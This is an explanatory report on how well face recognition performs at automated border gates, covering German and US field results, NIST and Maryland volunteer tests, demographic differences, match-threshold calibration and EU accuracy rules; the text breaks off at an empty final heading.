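*Multi-Spectral Facial Biometrics in Access Control* (Lai, Samoil and Yanushkevich, 2020) collects the early results from German project documents. Between October 2009 and September 2010, about 50,000 people used the gates and 86% got through without help. The other 14%, about 7,000 people, went to the manual lane. The face check failed for 5.5% of all users, at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%.

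Nuppeney (2012), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, gave slightly better figures in March 2012. About 500 people a day were using the gates and 88% passed. About 5% failed the face check and 7% did not pass for other reasons, such as a passport that failed inspection, a hit in a police database or failure to follow the instructions.

The 5% is a share of everyone who used the gates, though, and a traveller whose passport fails never reaches the camera. If all 7% had dropped out before that stage, five of every 93 people who reached the camera would have failed the face check, or 5.4%. The false non-match rate (FNMR) was therefore between about 5% and 5.4%, if the people who failed were genuine travellers and not impostors.

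Germany installed a second generation of gates at four airports in February and March 2014, with built-in lighting and a camera unit that adjusts for people between 1.2 and 2.2 metres tall. After more than 60,000 transactions in March, Nuppeney (2014) wrote in *Automated Border Control* that the overall reject rate was "still too high". The police wanted it below 10%, with face checks responsible for less than five percentage points. Electronic checks of the passport rejected fewer than 0.1% of travellers, so faulty chips were not the main cause.

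Lai and colleagues also cite a much wider range of results from a 2013 conference paper. They report that gates wrongly rejected 1.36% of travellers in Portugal, 18.18% in Denmark, and 9.30% of all 18,884 travellers in the sample. They probably misread the national rates, which are more likely for Portuguese and Danish passport holders who used the gates in Spain. The conference paper is about Spain's gates, and Denmark is not among the 13 European countries that Nuppeney listed in April 2014 as having automated border gates.

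The Danish group may also have been tiny, since two failures among eleven people would give 18.18%, as would four among 22. The range is therefore poor evidence that some countries ran much worse gates than others, and it may reflect differences between national passport photographs, or chance. The overall rate of 9.30% is more useful because it rests on a large sample, but Lai and colleagues do not give the corresponding FMR, so it cannot show whether Spain's gates were less accurate than Germany's or only stricter.

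### How closely the field results match the laboratory

The results at American gates come close to NIST's once both count only people with a live and a stored photograph. In NIST's boarding simulation, NEC-3, an algorithm from the company that supplied the government's software, missed 1.29% of searches when the gallery held one picture per person. At the gates in 2019, TVS missed about 2% of the travellers it photographed. For the 336 people photographed on the example flight, those rates give about four misses in the simulation and seven at the gate. The cameras never photographed another 84 people on that flight.

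In its August 2020 reply to GAO, DHS similarly wrote that the performance NIST had measured was "consistent with CBP operational performance metrics". That is fair for the matching step, but the two sets of figures came from different software. CBP officials told GAO that in December 2019 the agency was still using an algorithm that NIST's latest study of demographic differences had not covered, and that it switched in March 2020 to one that the study had covered.

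Other differences could move the comparison either way. NIST's galleries lacked passport and visa portraits, which made its test harder than the task at the border. NIST also counted searches, whereas CBP counted travellers, so the software at the border may have failed on more than 2% of individual photographs.

CBP's reported match rate at the gates was 98% in 2019 and 97% in September 2024, even though CBP had switched in between to a better algorithm, which was among the most accurate in NIST's study on many measures. CBP may have calculated the two rates differently, and it had extended the system to more airports and airlines by 2024. But if software had been the main cause of the failures, the rate should have risen. Poor live pictures and old gallery photographs are likelier causes.

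The gap between laboratory and field error rates was much larger in Germany. Lai and colleagues compare the 5% false rejection rate at EasyPASS with the best result in a 2010 NIST benchmark, 0.3%. Both figures are for a false match rate of 0.1%, so the threshold does not explain why the gates rejected genuine travellers about seventeen times as often. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to conditions at the airport and to untrained users. The gates may also have used a different algorithm from the one that did best in the benchmark, and a traveller who never looked at the camera properly may have counted as a failed face check.

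NIST's kiosk test is a closer laboratory counterpart to an e-gate. In October 2026, even the best software in that test rejected 3.34% of genuine pairs, though the false match rate (FMR) was set a hundred times lower than at the German gates. Laboratory error rates can therefore be about as high as those at the gates when the photographs are equally poor.

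## Photographs taken at the border and photographs on file

A face match can fail because the live photograph is poor, because the stored one is poor, or because the person's appearance has changed between the two. The live photograph varies most in quality because it depends on the gate, the camera, the light and how the traveller is standing, and the camera often has only a few seconds to take it.

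### What goes wrong at the camera

Grother and colleagues describe a typical picture from a US departure gate. The passenger is close to the lens, which distorts the face slightly. The head is at a slight angle because the camera took the picture without waiting for the passenger to look straight ahead. There is bright light behind the passenger, and a camera that adjusts its exposure to a bright background records the face too dark, which gives the software less contrast.

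A traveller's height can also affect the photograph. On his airport visits in June 2019, Grother saw children stand on tiptoe, unprompted, to reach a camera mounted more than five feet (1.5 metres) above the floor. This sometimes worked, but a short person in front of a high camera has to look up, and a tilted head can lower accuracy. Flights to Orlando carry unusually many children, so the error rate could differ between routes even if every gate had the same camera. Germany's 2014 e-gates had camera units that adjusted to the traveller's height. In the United States, CBP's test unit recommended standards to ensure that airlines' cameras could photograph people of all heights. According to GAO, CBP officials said they would not require particular cameras because they did not want to dictate what airlines and airports bought.

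Sometimes the camera takes no picture. Some of the cameras Grother watched did not trigger, and others triggered only after the passenger had stepped away and come back. The cause may be sunglasses, strict quality checks, a passenger who is out of view, or a camera that needs a restart. CBP's testers saw cameras malfunction during boarding at all three airports they visited in 2019. If the camera takes a picture but the software cannot make a template from it, the system rejects the attempt, possibly without any signal to the passenger, who then has no reason to try again.

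### The flight on which a quarter of travellers did not match

On four of the five flights that GAO's staff watched in 2019, most travellers matched at the first or second attempt. On the fifth, about 25% did not match even after several attempts.

After GAO told CBP, CBP officials checked other flights at the same airport and found similar results. They traced the problem to the lighting in one terminal, which made the photographs too poor to match, and worked with the airport to correct it. The matching service was the same one that recognised 98% of photographed travellers across the country, so the difference almost certainly came from the gate. Taking a second photograph helps when a passenger blinked or looked away, but it does little when the gate is badly lit, because the next picture has the same fault.

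A few gates like this could account for most of the errors in a national average. If the system failed to match 25% of photographed passengers on 6% of flights and only 0.5% on the rest, the overall match rate would still be 98%. Nobody has published the distribution across flights, so it is not known whether the 2% of failures in the 2019 test were spread evenly or came mostly from a few bad gates. Better software would help if the failures were spread evenly, while better lamps would help if they were concentrated at a few gates.

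When CBP reviewed a sample of flights, it also found that one airport's camera system was sending mirror images of passengers, which TVS could not process. CBP had the airport's supplier change the set-up. A benchmark that uses correctly stored photographs cannot reveal this kind of error.

### Volunteer tests in Maryland

The DHS Science and Technology Directorate sponsors scenario evaluations at the Maryland Test Facility in Upper Marlboro. Since 2018 these have included the "Biometric Technology Rallies". Companies supply cameras and, in later rallies, matching software. Volunteers from the public walk through a mock checkpoint without an operator's help. The testers know who each volunteer is, so they can score every attempt.

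The first Rally had 363 volunteers, and each system had to keep the average transaction under ten seconds. In *An Investigation of High-Throughput Biometric Systems*, Howard, Blanchard and colleagues (2018) compared the results with what the systems' designers had expected. The designers had predicted matching errors fairly well, but they had not predicted how often their cameras would fail to obtain a usable picture, which was the main reason that systems failed to identify people.

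A later paper, *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020), used 3,324 face pictures of 333 of these volunteers from 11 cameras, each of which had failed to supply a picture of some people. If each camera supplied at most one picture per person, about 9% of the possible 3,663 pictures were missing.

In 2019 the testers combined 14 capture systems with 15 matching algorithms, some of them for irises or fingerprints, and again set a limit of ten seconds. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that four algorithms identified every volunteer when they used pictures from one particular camera. Other combinations fell well below the target. Defense Daily reported that 12 of the 97 combinations met the test's goals.

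Some of the perfect scores may be partly due to luck. A later analysis of the 2019 Rally covered 422 volunteers, and a system that fails for 0.7% of people would still have about a one in twenty chance of identifying all of them. With 97 combinations in the test, a few could have reached 100% this way. On a flight with 420 passengers, the same failure rate would leave about three people unidentified.

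The 2022 Rally was harder in one respect because the 575 volunteers walked through in groups of two or four (MeriTalk). Over 11 days, the facility tested four cameras with ten algorithms each, according to Federal News Network's *DHS S&T concludes facial recognition can work for small groups*. The best of the 40 combinations identified 97% of people in less than two seconds each. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reports that the camera was still the major source of errors.

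The 2022 test also measured how often cameras photographed people who had not agreed to take part, as Grother had seen happen to airline staff at real gates. Nextgov's *DHS tests show facial recognition tech has varied results, but gaining ground* (2023) reports that in Maryland, 37 of the 40 combinations captured fewer than 1% of the people outside the area for participants. Arun Vemury, who directs the DHS biometrics centre, took this as evidence that industry can solve the problem if buyers make it a requirement.

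Slower checks have done better. In 2023 and 2024 DHS tested the identity-check units that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses at airport security, with more than 1,600 volunteers. According to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), capture and matching each worked more than 99% of the time, with no significant variation by age, gender, race or skin tone. The full check took 23 seconds on average. The extra time may explain part of the improvement, but the equipment was also newer and the task was different.

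DHS said in January 2025 that its face systems worked more than 99% of the time on average when fully operational, Biometric Update reported. An average across several systems can be higher than the figure for a single system. CBP's match rate at departure gates, for instance, was 97% in September 2024.

### Skin tone and the choice of camera

The Maryland tests photograph the same volunteers with many cameras, so researchers can separate the effect of the camera from that of the software. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) covers 11 systems from the 2018 Rally, all studied with the same matching algorithm. When the algorithm compared two pictures of the same person, it tended to give higher scores to people with lighter skin. The size of this effect depended on which camera had taken the picture.

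Sirotin and Vemury (2021) extended the analysis to 148 combinations of camera and algorithm, with 422 volunteers from 2019 and 560 from 2020. For each combination they built a statistical model to predict a person's score from eight characteristics: gender, race, age, height, eyewear, eye colour, handedness and the lightness of the face. They kept only the characteristics that improved the prediction. Lightness stayed in 61% of the models and race in only 6%, and every model that included race also included lightness. Knowing a volunteer's race therefore added little once the lightness of the face was known.

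Skin lightness may matter because a camera's sensor can record only a limited range of brightness, and if its settings suit pale faces, it will lose detail in dark ones. Taller people and people in glasses also tended to score lower, probably because of where the camera was mounted and because glasses cover part of the face. An airport can deal with these causes by changing the lighting, moving the camera or asking people to take their glasses off.

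A lower score causes an error only if it falls below the match threshold, so these models show which people are closer to rejection but not how many the system rejects. NIST's error rates follow a similar pattern, however. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, found that with border photographs, algorithms generally failed more often to recognise people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Mugshots gave different results, which the summary of their findings on the website Explore AI Ethics (2019) attributes to image quality, because police take mugshots with a set-up designed to photograph people of all races well. A supplier's system could therefore have equal error rates across groups on mugshots but unequal ones at a border gate.

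### Two kiosks and 624 volunteers

A Maryland test of two kiosks provides the clearest example of a fault that stored photographs did not reveal. Both kiosks were already in limited use and about to go into wider service for travellers. *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025) reports the test, in which 624 volunteers used both kiosks. Kiosk A failed to obtain an acceptable picture of two people (0.32%), and kiosk B failed for 44 (7.05%). Both kiosks failed for only one person.

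Kiosk B failed more often for some groups than for others. It failed for 19 of the 79 people with a head covering (24%), compared with 25 of the other 545 (5%). It failed for 30 of the 195 people in glasses (15%), compared with 14 of the other 429 (3%). (The paper's table of counts swaps the labels of these groups, but only this reading fits its percentages.) It also failed more often for older people. The researchers estimated that, with other characteristics held constant, kiosk B would fail for 8.0% of people with the darkest skin in the sample and 0.45% of those with the lightest.

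The researchers suspected the face detector, the part of the software that finds a face in the picture before matching begins. Kiosk B used a free detector from OpenCV, a software library that developers download more than half a million times a day. This detector, an older type called a Haar cascade, looks for fixed patterns of light and dark, such as eyes that are darker than the cheeks. To test their suspicion, the researchers ran three free detectors on two sets of pictures of the same volunteers. One set was portraits that followed the rules for identity documents, with a grey background and no glasses or hats. The other came from kiosk A.

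| Face detector | Faces missed in the portraits | Faces missed in kiosk A's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, Haar cascade | 0.32% | 8.36% |
| Dlib, an older method | 0% | 4.02% |
| Neural network | 0% | 0% |

The three detectors performed almost identically on the portraits. On the kiosk's pictures, the Haar cascade missed 52 of 622 faces and the neural network missed none. The Haar cascade's error rate of 8.36% is close to kiosk B's own 7.05%, so the detector is the likely cause of kiosk B's failures. For Dlib's detector, the strongest predictor of failure was instead height. According to the paper's abstract, the failure rate rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. That range is an estimate for the Haar cascade on kiosk A's pictures, and kiosk B's own range was the narrower one given above.

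Cook and her colleagues suggest why earlier tests could have missed the fault. The developers may have used well-controlled pictures, on which the detector works, or tested mostly light-skinned people, which would have made the average error rate look low. Buyers also seldom ask about face detection, because they assume it is a solved problem.

Reusing pictures from a system in service can also make any detector look better than it is, because the collection leaves out the people the system failed to photograph. The researchers excluded kiosk B's pictures from the comparison for this reason. NIST's departure photographs, which came from cameras at real gates, could have the same weakness.

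The volunteer tests also leave out some conditions of real travel. Volunteers have agreed to take part and know roughly what the test is for. They have no plane to catch, and no airline agent decides whether to use the camera. The stored photographs are better organised than a government's. In a May 2019 test of nine cameras, staff compared new pictures of 345 people with photographs from visits one to five years earlier and with fresh portraits by a trained operator (*Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021)). Every volunteer had a picture on file under the right name. The facility also keeps suppliers anonymous in its Rally results, so an airport cannot use them to look up the camera it is thinking of buying.

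### The photograph on file

At a real border, some travellers have no usable picture in the gallery, and no camera at the gate can make up for this. They include first-time visitors, people whose names do not match their records, people exempt from visas under a trade agreement, and people whose picture on file is too poor for the software to turn into a template.

An agency can count the passengers on a manifest for whom it found no photograph, but Grother and colleagues note that this count combines people who have no picture on file with people whose picture was missed because of a name error. Better record matching would help only the people with name errors. The software logs each failure to make a template, so the agency can count those separately. In the 2017 US pilot, 1% of passengers had no gallery photograph, which would be about four people on a flight of 420. CBP's more recent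 figure of 3% would be about 13.

A poor picture on file can also cause problems for longer than a poor live one. A live picture can be retaken in a few seconds, but the stored picture goes into the gallery for every flight the traveller takes until the agency gets a better one. It can also affect other passengers, because the software is more likely to match the traveller to one of them. Storing several pictures of each person reduces both risks.

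Photographs copied from paper documents often cause problems. In a later Maryland test, suppliers' software had to match a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* lists document scanning among the main difficulties. An e-gate avoids this problem by reading the digital photograph from the passport's chip.

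Even a good photograph on file becomes outdated as the person ages. In NIST's mugshot tests in October 2026, the median developer's software failed about 1.4 times as often on pairs taken 12 or more years apart as on mugshots overall. The best software did equally well on both, so ageing adds little to the errors of the best current software on good photographs, though it may matter more when the live picture is also poor.

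Changes in appearance over a shorter time may explain part of the difference between men and women. Sirotin and Vemury found that women scored lower than men in 46% of their models when the stored pictures came from earlier visits. With good pictures taken on the same day, fewer than half as many models showed the effect. A DHS report dated August 2023 found that three-quarters of systems gave women lower scores. According to Biometric Update, the report suggests that women change their hair and make-up more often than men do. A newer photograph can reduce this difference too, without any change to the software.

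Old photographs could also create an apparent difference between nationalities. Grother and colleagues point out that people from some regions may travel to the United States less often, so their stored pictures would be older. An agency that compared error rates by nationality without checking the age of the photographs might blame the algorithm for the difference.

### Grading a photograph before matching

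One way to reduce these errors is to grade each photograph when it is taken and ask for another if the grade is low. Until recently there was no common way to do this. In 2022 a project called "Facial Metrics for EES" set out to write free software that grades face pictures, mainly for border control (*State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022)). The software is called OFIQ, for Open Source Face Image Quality. Project members also contributed to the revision of ISO/IEC 29794-5, the international standard for face image quality, which came out in 2025. Two airports that both use OFIQ can compare the quality of their pictures directly, whereas match scores have no common scale.

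A quality grade is useful only if it predicts matching errors. *Face Image Quality Assessment* (2020), a survey of grading methods, describes the usual test. The tester fixes the match threshold, grades every pair of photographs, throws out the lowest-graded pairs a few at a time and recalculates the error rate for the rest each time. The faster the error rate falls, the better the grade predicts errors.

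Suppose 20 of 1,000 genuine pairs fail to match, an FNMR of 2%, and the tester throws out the 50 pairs with the lowest grades. If the grade doesn't predict failures, those 50 will include about one of the 20, and the FNMR will stay at about 2%. If the grade predicts failures well, they might include 12, leaving eight failures among 950 pairs and an FNMR of 0.84%.

At a gate, however, the 50 discarded pairs are travellers who must pose again, and 38 of them would have matched the first time. A strict quality check can just move the errors to the capture stage, as when kiosk B rejected many of its own pictures. If a check rejects pictures of dark-skinned people more often, the matching statistics will look fairer while more of those travellers end up at the manual desk. Sirotin and Vemury listed the relationship between quality grades and demographic groups as an open question in 2021.

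They also matched causes of low scores with measures that could detect them. For skin tone they listed the camera's brightness range, colour balance and lighting, and for height the distance, lens and pose. They had no quality measure for the effects of age or gender. A sharp, evenly lit photograph may still be too old to resemble the traveller, and an agency needs to know when it was taken to detect this.

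## Match thresholds set on one set of faces and used on another

Even when both photographs are good, the result of a face check depends on the match threshold. Someone has to choose this number before the system is in use, usually with photographs of people other than the travellers it will check.

### How a supplier sets a threshold

Engineers call this step calibration, and it works the same way as fixing the false match rate (FMR) in NIST's benchmark. A supplier with one photograph of each of 2,000 people can make 1,999,000 pairs of different people. For a target FMR of 0.05%, the supplier sets the threshold at about the 1,000th-highest score among these pairs, which is the 99.95th percentile. The supplier enters this threshold in the software's settings, and the gate applies it to everyone.

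Pairs of pictures of the same person play no part in the choice. They show only what the threshold costs in false non-matches (FNMR).

According to NIST, system owners often adopt the threshold that the developer or supplier recommends. The developer often bases it on internal trials, and the people in those trials may differ from the people who will use the system. The system then applies the same value to everyone because it usually cannot adjust the threshold to the person in the picture.

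### Why strict targets are fragile

With the same 2,000 photographs, a target of one in a million would put the threshold at the second-highest of two million scores. Grother attributes very high scores between supposedly different people to twins, siblings and labelling errors that give one person two identities. One mislabelled photograph in the supplier's collection could push the threshold far too high.

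More photographs reduce this problem, but they do not help if the travellers at the border differ from the people in the collection. Suppose that the scores for pairs of different people in the supplier's collection follow a bell curve (the normal distribution). At the border, these scores might be half a standard deviation higher on average, or they might have the same average but a standard deviation 20% larger. The table gives the FMR at the border in each case if the threshold stays where the supplier set it.

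| Target FMR | FMR if scores are half a standard deviation higher | FMR if scores vary 20% more |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% (2.2 times the target) | 14.3% (1.4 times) |
| 0.1% | 0.48% (4.8 times) | 0.50% (5 times) |
| 0.001% | 0.0083% (8 times) | 0.019% (19 times) |

The same small shift in the curve multiplies the error more when the target is stricter. A strict threshold lies far out in the tail, where so few scores remain that a slight shift brings in many times more. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, so these multipliers are only illustrative. The true ones depend on the shape of the tail, where a supplier has the least data.

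### Thresholds from synthetic faces

The obvious remedy is to calibrate the threshold on photographs from the border. An agency does not need real impostors, because it can compare photographs of any two different travellers. CBP did something similar in its 2019 test when it compared travellers with the galleries of flights they were not on. But legal, practical and privacy limits often make real border photographs unavailable, and developers have looked to computer-generated faces as a substitute.

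In *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, a July 2026 study from the University of Oulu in Finland, Apila tested how well thresholds set on synthetic faces carry over to other pictures. The study used one small face recognition model, EdgeFace, built for devices with little computing power. EdgeFace scores 99.80% on a common benchmark, almost the same as models about 18 times its size.

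Apila calibrated it on two synthetic collections. FLUXSyn-ID contains 14,889 invented people, each with a document-style portrait and some "live" pictures. Syn-Multi-PIE contains 10,000, with controlled changes of lighting and pose. Each collection gave 100 million pairs of different people. For a target FMR of 0.1%, the same model's threshold was 0.492 on FLUXSyn-ID and 0.640 on Syn-Multi-PIE.

Apila then applied each threshold to the other synthetic collection and to two sets of real photographs. Color FERET contains frontal pictures of 994 people, taken in controlled conditions. CFPW contains pictures of 500 people with large differences in expression and lighting. All the thresholds in the table were meant to give an FMR of 0.1%.

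| Threshold set on | Used on | Observed FMR | Observed FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | Syn-Multi-PIE (synthetic) | 2.39% | 0.07% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | FLUXSyn-ID (synthetic) | 0.0006% | 0.21% |
| FLUXSyn-ID | Color FERET (real, controlled) | 0.0007% | 0% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | Color FERET (real, controlled) | 0.0002% | 0.33% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | CFPW (real, unconstrained) | under 0.0002% | 28.47% |

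In the first row, the threshold let through 24 times as many false matches as intended. The model gave pairs of different people an average score of 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE and 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID, so a threshold set on FLUXSyn-ID was too low for Syn-Multi-PIE. As in the bell-curve example, the error grew relative to the target when the target was stricter. When Apila tightened the target a hundredfold, to 0.001%, the observed FMR fell only eighteenfold, to 0.132%, which is 132 times the target.

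Real photographs produced the opposite error. Strangers in both real sets scored only 0.015 on average, so the synthetic thresholds were much too high. The observed FMR was less than a hundredth of the target, but the thresholds also rejected genuine pairs. The Syn-Multi-PIE threshold rejected 12 of the 3,652 genuine pairs in the controlled set and about 6,190 of the 21,735 (28%) in the unconstrained one. Genuine pairs scored 0.876 on average in the controlled set but 0.692 in the unconstrained set, not far above the threshold of 0.640. Calibrating on both synthetic collections together halved the rejection rate for genuine pairs in the unconstrained set, to 14%.

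The 2.39% is weaker evidence of a danger at borders than it first appears, because it comes from applying a threshold from one set of invented faces to another. Apila did this to isolate the effect, not to imitate a real system. The 28% comes from real photographs but from a single small model, and a larger one would probably do better. Apila tested no deployed system or border images, and did not model differences between cameras. Apila judges that conditions in the EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) lie somewhere between those of the two real sets. If so, a gate with this model and threshold could reject anything from 0.33% to 28% of genuine travellers, a range too wide for planning staffing.

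Apila recommends using synthetic faces only for a first calibration, then checking the threshold on real pictures like those the system will process. The check matters most for thresholds that are too low. Staff soon notice a threshold that is too high because genuine travellers queue at the manual desk, but nobody complains when a gate accepts an impostor. Lower thresholds also let through more manipulated passport photographs.

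### What European rules require

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets accuracy targets for the central system that stores and compares EES records. Face verification must have an FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and fingerprint verification must have an FNMR below 0.5% at the same FMR. When the system searches the whole database with a face and fingerprints together, it must miss fewer than 1% of enrolled travellers, at a setting where one in 1,000 searches for people who are not enrolled returns a match.

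The EU's face target is modest by laboratory standards. In NIST's October 2026 results for visa and border photographs, the median developer had an FNMR of 0.78% at an FMR 500 times stricter than the EU's. With kiosk photographs, even the best software had an FNMR of 3.34%, at an FMR 50 times stricter. That software would reject fewer people at the EU's looser setting, but a system that received pictures of that quality could still miss the target.

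The decision also requires eu-LISA to measure accuracy at least once a month on images that member states capture at their borders. To estimate the FMR, the system compares a traveller's image with others drawn at random from the database. This avoids calibrating on the wrong population. But a random pair will often be a man and a woman, or two people decades apart in age, whereas an impostor would look for a passport whose holder resembles them. The rate from random pairs will understate the chance that a real impostor gets through.

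These targets do not cover the face checks that each country runs on its own equipment. Apila notes that no EU rule specifies how member states should set the thresholds for those checks. In 2015 Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommended an FNMR below 5% at an FMR of 0.1% for automated gates, which Apila considers out of date. At Germany's e-gates in 2010 and 2012, the face check failed for about 5% of users at the same FMR. Two countries could now run identical software at quite different thresholds without breaking the rules on the central system.

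The local threshold matters most on a first visit, when a visitor who needs no visa has no EES record and can only be compared with the picture in their passport. Frontex guidelines require this comparison before the officer or machine enrols the traveller. If an impostor passes it, the EES may store the impostor's face under the false name. Later checks against that record would correctly match the impostor's face, however strict the central threshold was.

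### One threshold, different false match rates

Even a threshold set on passengers at the airport where it will be used reflects an average over all of them. Software is worse at telling people apart in some groups than in others, so the same threshold produces different false match rates for different groups.

In slides updated in December 2025, NIST reports false match rates for an algorithm from the developer Innovatrics at a threshold with a nominal rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. The rate was about one in 16,000 for pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, about one in 200 for pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about one in 72 for pairs of Nigerian women over 65. All three exceed the nominal rate, but they come from pairs of people of the same sex, age group and country, who probably look more alike than the pairs used to calculate the nominal rate.

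A false match rate of one in 72 is 1.4%, or 28 times the EU's rate of 0.05%, even though the threshold is nominally 17 times stricter than the EU requires. An owner who looked only at the nominal rate would have no reason to suspect this.

The difference affects security more than convenience. An elderly Nigerian woman using her own passport is no more likely to be turned away because of it. But if another Nigerian woman of about her age stole the passport, the gate would be over 200 times as likely to accept the thief as it would if both were young Polish men.

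NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to faces that are anatomically similar. False match rates differ between groups when an algorithm gives one group higher scores than another, as in the bell-curve example. One possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few pictures of the higher-scoring group. Most algorithms falsely match women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young more often than others. Some algorithms from Asian developers are exceptions, which fits the explanation about training pictures.

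Better cameras and lighting will not remove these differences. Poor photographs make software reject genuine travellers, and the Maryland tests found that this happens more often in some groups than in others. False match rates vary between groups even when every picture is a well-lit frontal portrait, and they vary much more than false rejection rates do. Critics say the images in NIST's tests are too good to represent real conditions. NIST accepts that it does not have every kind of poor image, but replies that the high false match rates appeared without any poor images. Worse pictures could widen or narrow the gap depending on the algorithm, and researchers have not yet fully measured this effect.

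The gap in false matches between groups varies widely by algorithm. In NIST's tests of 1:N searches, one algorithm falsely matched West African women about four times as often as East European women, and another did so about 60 times as often. NIST adjusted these results for how many people from each group were in the gallery.

Searching a large gallery magnifies the difference. NIST illustrates this with a hypothetical gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. It assumes that photos of two different women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, photos of two different men once in ten million, and photos of a woman and a man never. About 18% of searches for women who are not in the gallery would then return a false match, compared with 0.8% for men, even though the gallery has four times as many men.

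In a watch-list search, the people harmed are those the software wrongly flags. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and federal regulators later banned it from doing so for five years. The regulators noted more false positives in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Differences between the stores' cameras or photographs may explain part of this.

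Twins are the extreme case. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, set thresholds so that one in 10,000 pairs of different people of the same sex would match in a general collection of mugshots. At those thresholds, five algorithms that did well on mugshots matched more than 99% of pairs of identical twins and between 78% and 85% of pairs of same-sex fraternal twins. Newer algorithms did no better than older ones. A threshold high enough to separate twins would reject too many genuine users for the system to be usable. By Grother's figures, about 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin, so few travellers could exploit this.

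### Choosing a threshold for the hardest group

NIST suggests that owners have an outside body test a system before use. Owners can also run the system offline on large batches of images, which gives enough comparisons to measure rare errors. They should then set the threshold using the group with the highest false positive rate, so that no group falls below the intended level of security.

A higher threshold also rejects more genuine travellers from every group, including those for whom the old threshold was already strict enough. An e-gate could in principle avoid some of this by using a threshold based on the sex, date of birth and nationality stored on the passport chip. But it would then reject more genuine travellers from the groups with higher thresholds, so older Nigerian women, for example, would go to the manual desk more often.

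Either compromise is smaller with an algorithm whose false match rates differ less between groups. NIST publishes the best and worst false match rates across groups for each algorithm in its 1:1 test, so a buyer can compare algorithms before choosing a supplier.

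## Gate staff, travellers and the return to manual checks

At US departure gates, airline staff largely decide who stands in front of the camera, and the match threshold makes no difference to passengers who don't. GAO reports that during the 2019 test, agents sent some passengers, such as families and people in wheelchairs, straight to manual boarding to save time. Grother and his colleagues had noted that staff did the same with very tall and very short travellers. In manual boarding, the agent compares the passenger with the passport by eye, and TVS receives no photograph.

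Airlines took part voluntarily, so an agent could board anyone manually for any reason. CBP officials told GAO that airlines had an incentive to take good photographs to avoid delays. Agents who want to avoid delays also have a reason to skip the camera when a passenger looks likely to hold up boarding.

The 2019 capture rate counted only travellers aged 14 to 79, so skipping a child did not lower it, but skipping the whole family did, because the parents were missed too. The rule that took effect in December 2025 ended these age limits for photographs, according to the Federal Register (2025), so a photograph is now also missing for every non-citizen child whom an agent waves past the camera.

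### The match rate if nobody had skipped the camera

TVS's 98% match rate in 2019 covers only the passengers whom the cameras photographed. To estimate the rate for everyone, let c be the capture rate, m the match rate among photographed passengers, and x the match rate that TVS would have achieved among the rest. Then

match rate for everyone = c × m + (1 − c) × x

With c at 80% and m at 98%, this comes to 78.4% plus a fifth of x. Nobody has measured x. The rate for everyone would be 98.4% if TVS would have matched all the missing passengers, and 78.4% if it would have matched none. The range is 20 points wide because a fifth of the passengers are missing, and more data on photographed passengers would not narrow it.

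The table applies the formula to the example flight, on which the cameras photographed 336 of 420 passengers and missed 84.

| Assumed match rate among the 84 missing passengers | Matched out of 84 | Match rate for all 420 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (best case) | 84 | 98.4% |
| 98% (same as the photographed passengers) | 82 | 98.0% |
| 95% (like passengers over 70 in 2017) | 80 | 97.4% |
| 75% (like the badly lit flight in 2019) | 63 | 93.4% |
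| 0% (worst case) | 0 | 78.4% |

The reported 98% is close to the top of the range, so the true figure could be at most 0.4 points higher but almost 20 points lower.

Both extremes are unlikely. Some of the missing fifth were at gates where the camera had broken down or staff had set it up wrongly. These failures don't depend on what passengers look like, so TVS would probably have matched about 98% of the people affected. The passengers agents chose to skip, such as wheelchair users, are probably harder to match. GAO lists these causes without giving their shares. If each accounted for half of the missing passengers, and TVS would have matched 75% of those agents skipped, the match rate for everyone would be 95.7%. The failure rate would be 4.3%, more than double the reported 2%.

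For a single group the uncertainty can be much larger. Suppose 100 wheelchair users board, the cameras photograph 20 of them and TVS matches 19. The match rate would be 95%, but if all 100 had been photographed it could have been anywhere from 19% to 99%. In August 2020 DHS told GAO that CBP's operating data showed no measurable difference in matching between demographic groups. Those data leave out everyone who skipped the camera, and CBP does not hold data on travellers' race or ethnicity.

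### Alerts that officers did not use

CBP's test unit found that officers did not use or respond to the alerts TVS can send them after a failed match. TVS does not search law enforcement records, so the alerts gave officers nothing to act on. At the 90% match rate CBP required, one in ten photographed passengers would set off an alert. At the measured 98%, the example flight would produce about seven alerts, probably all for genuine passengers.

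The officers the testers interviewed either called their training inadequate or did not remember having any. The test unit concluded that this had not affected operations.

After a failed match, then, the decision normally falls to the gate agent, who checks the passport and can call CBP if something looks wrong. This limits how much security the software can add. Suppose the software wrongly accepts a share m of impostors, and the agent wrongly accepts a share h of those whom the software stops. The share who get through is

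m + (1 − m) × h

which is never smaller than h. With perfect software, m is zero and the share is still h. Better software helps only if a failed match makes the agent look harder, and an agent who sees several genuine passengers fail on every flight has little reason to.

Travellers arriving in the United States face a much stronger check, secondary inspection, if both of their comparisons fail. The fallback at European e-gates is more like the one at the departure gate. *Solving the Border Control Problem* (2016) points out that when a gate fails, the decision depends on a passport officer's skill at matching a face to a document.

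### How accurately people match faces

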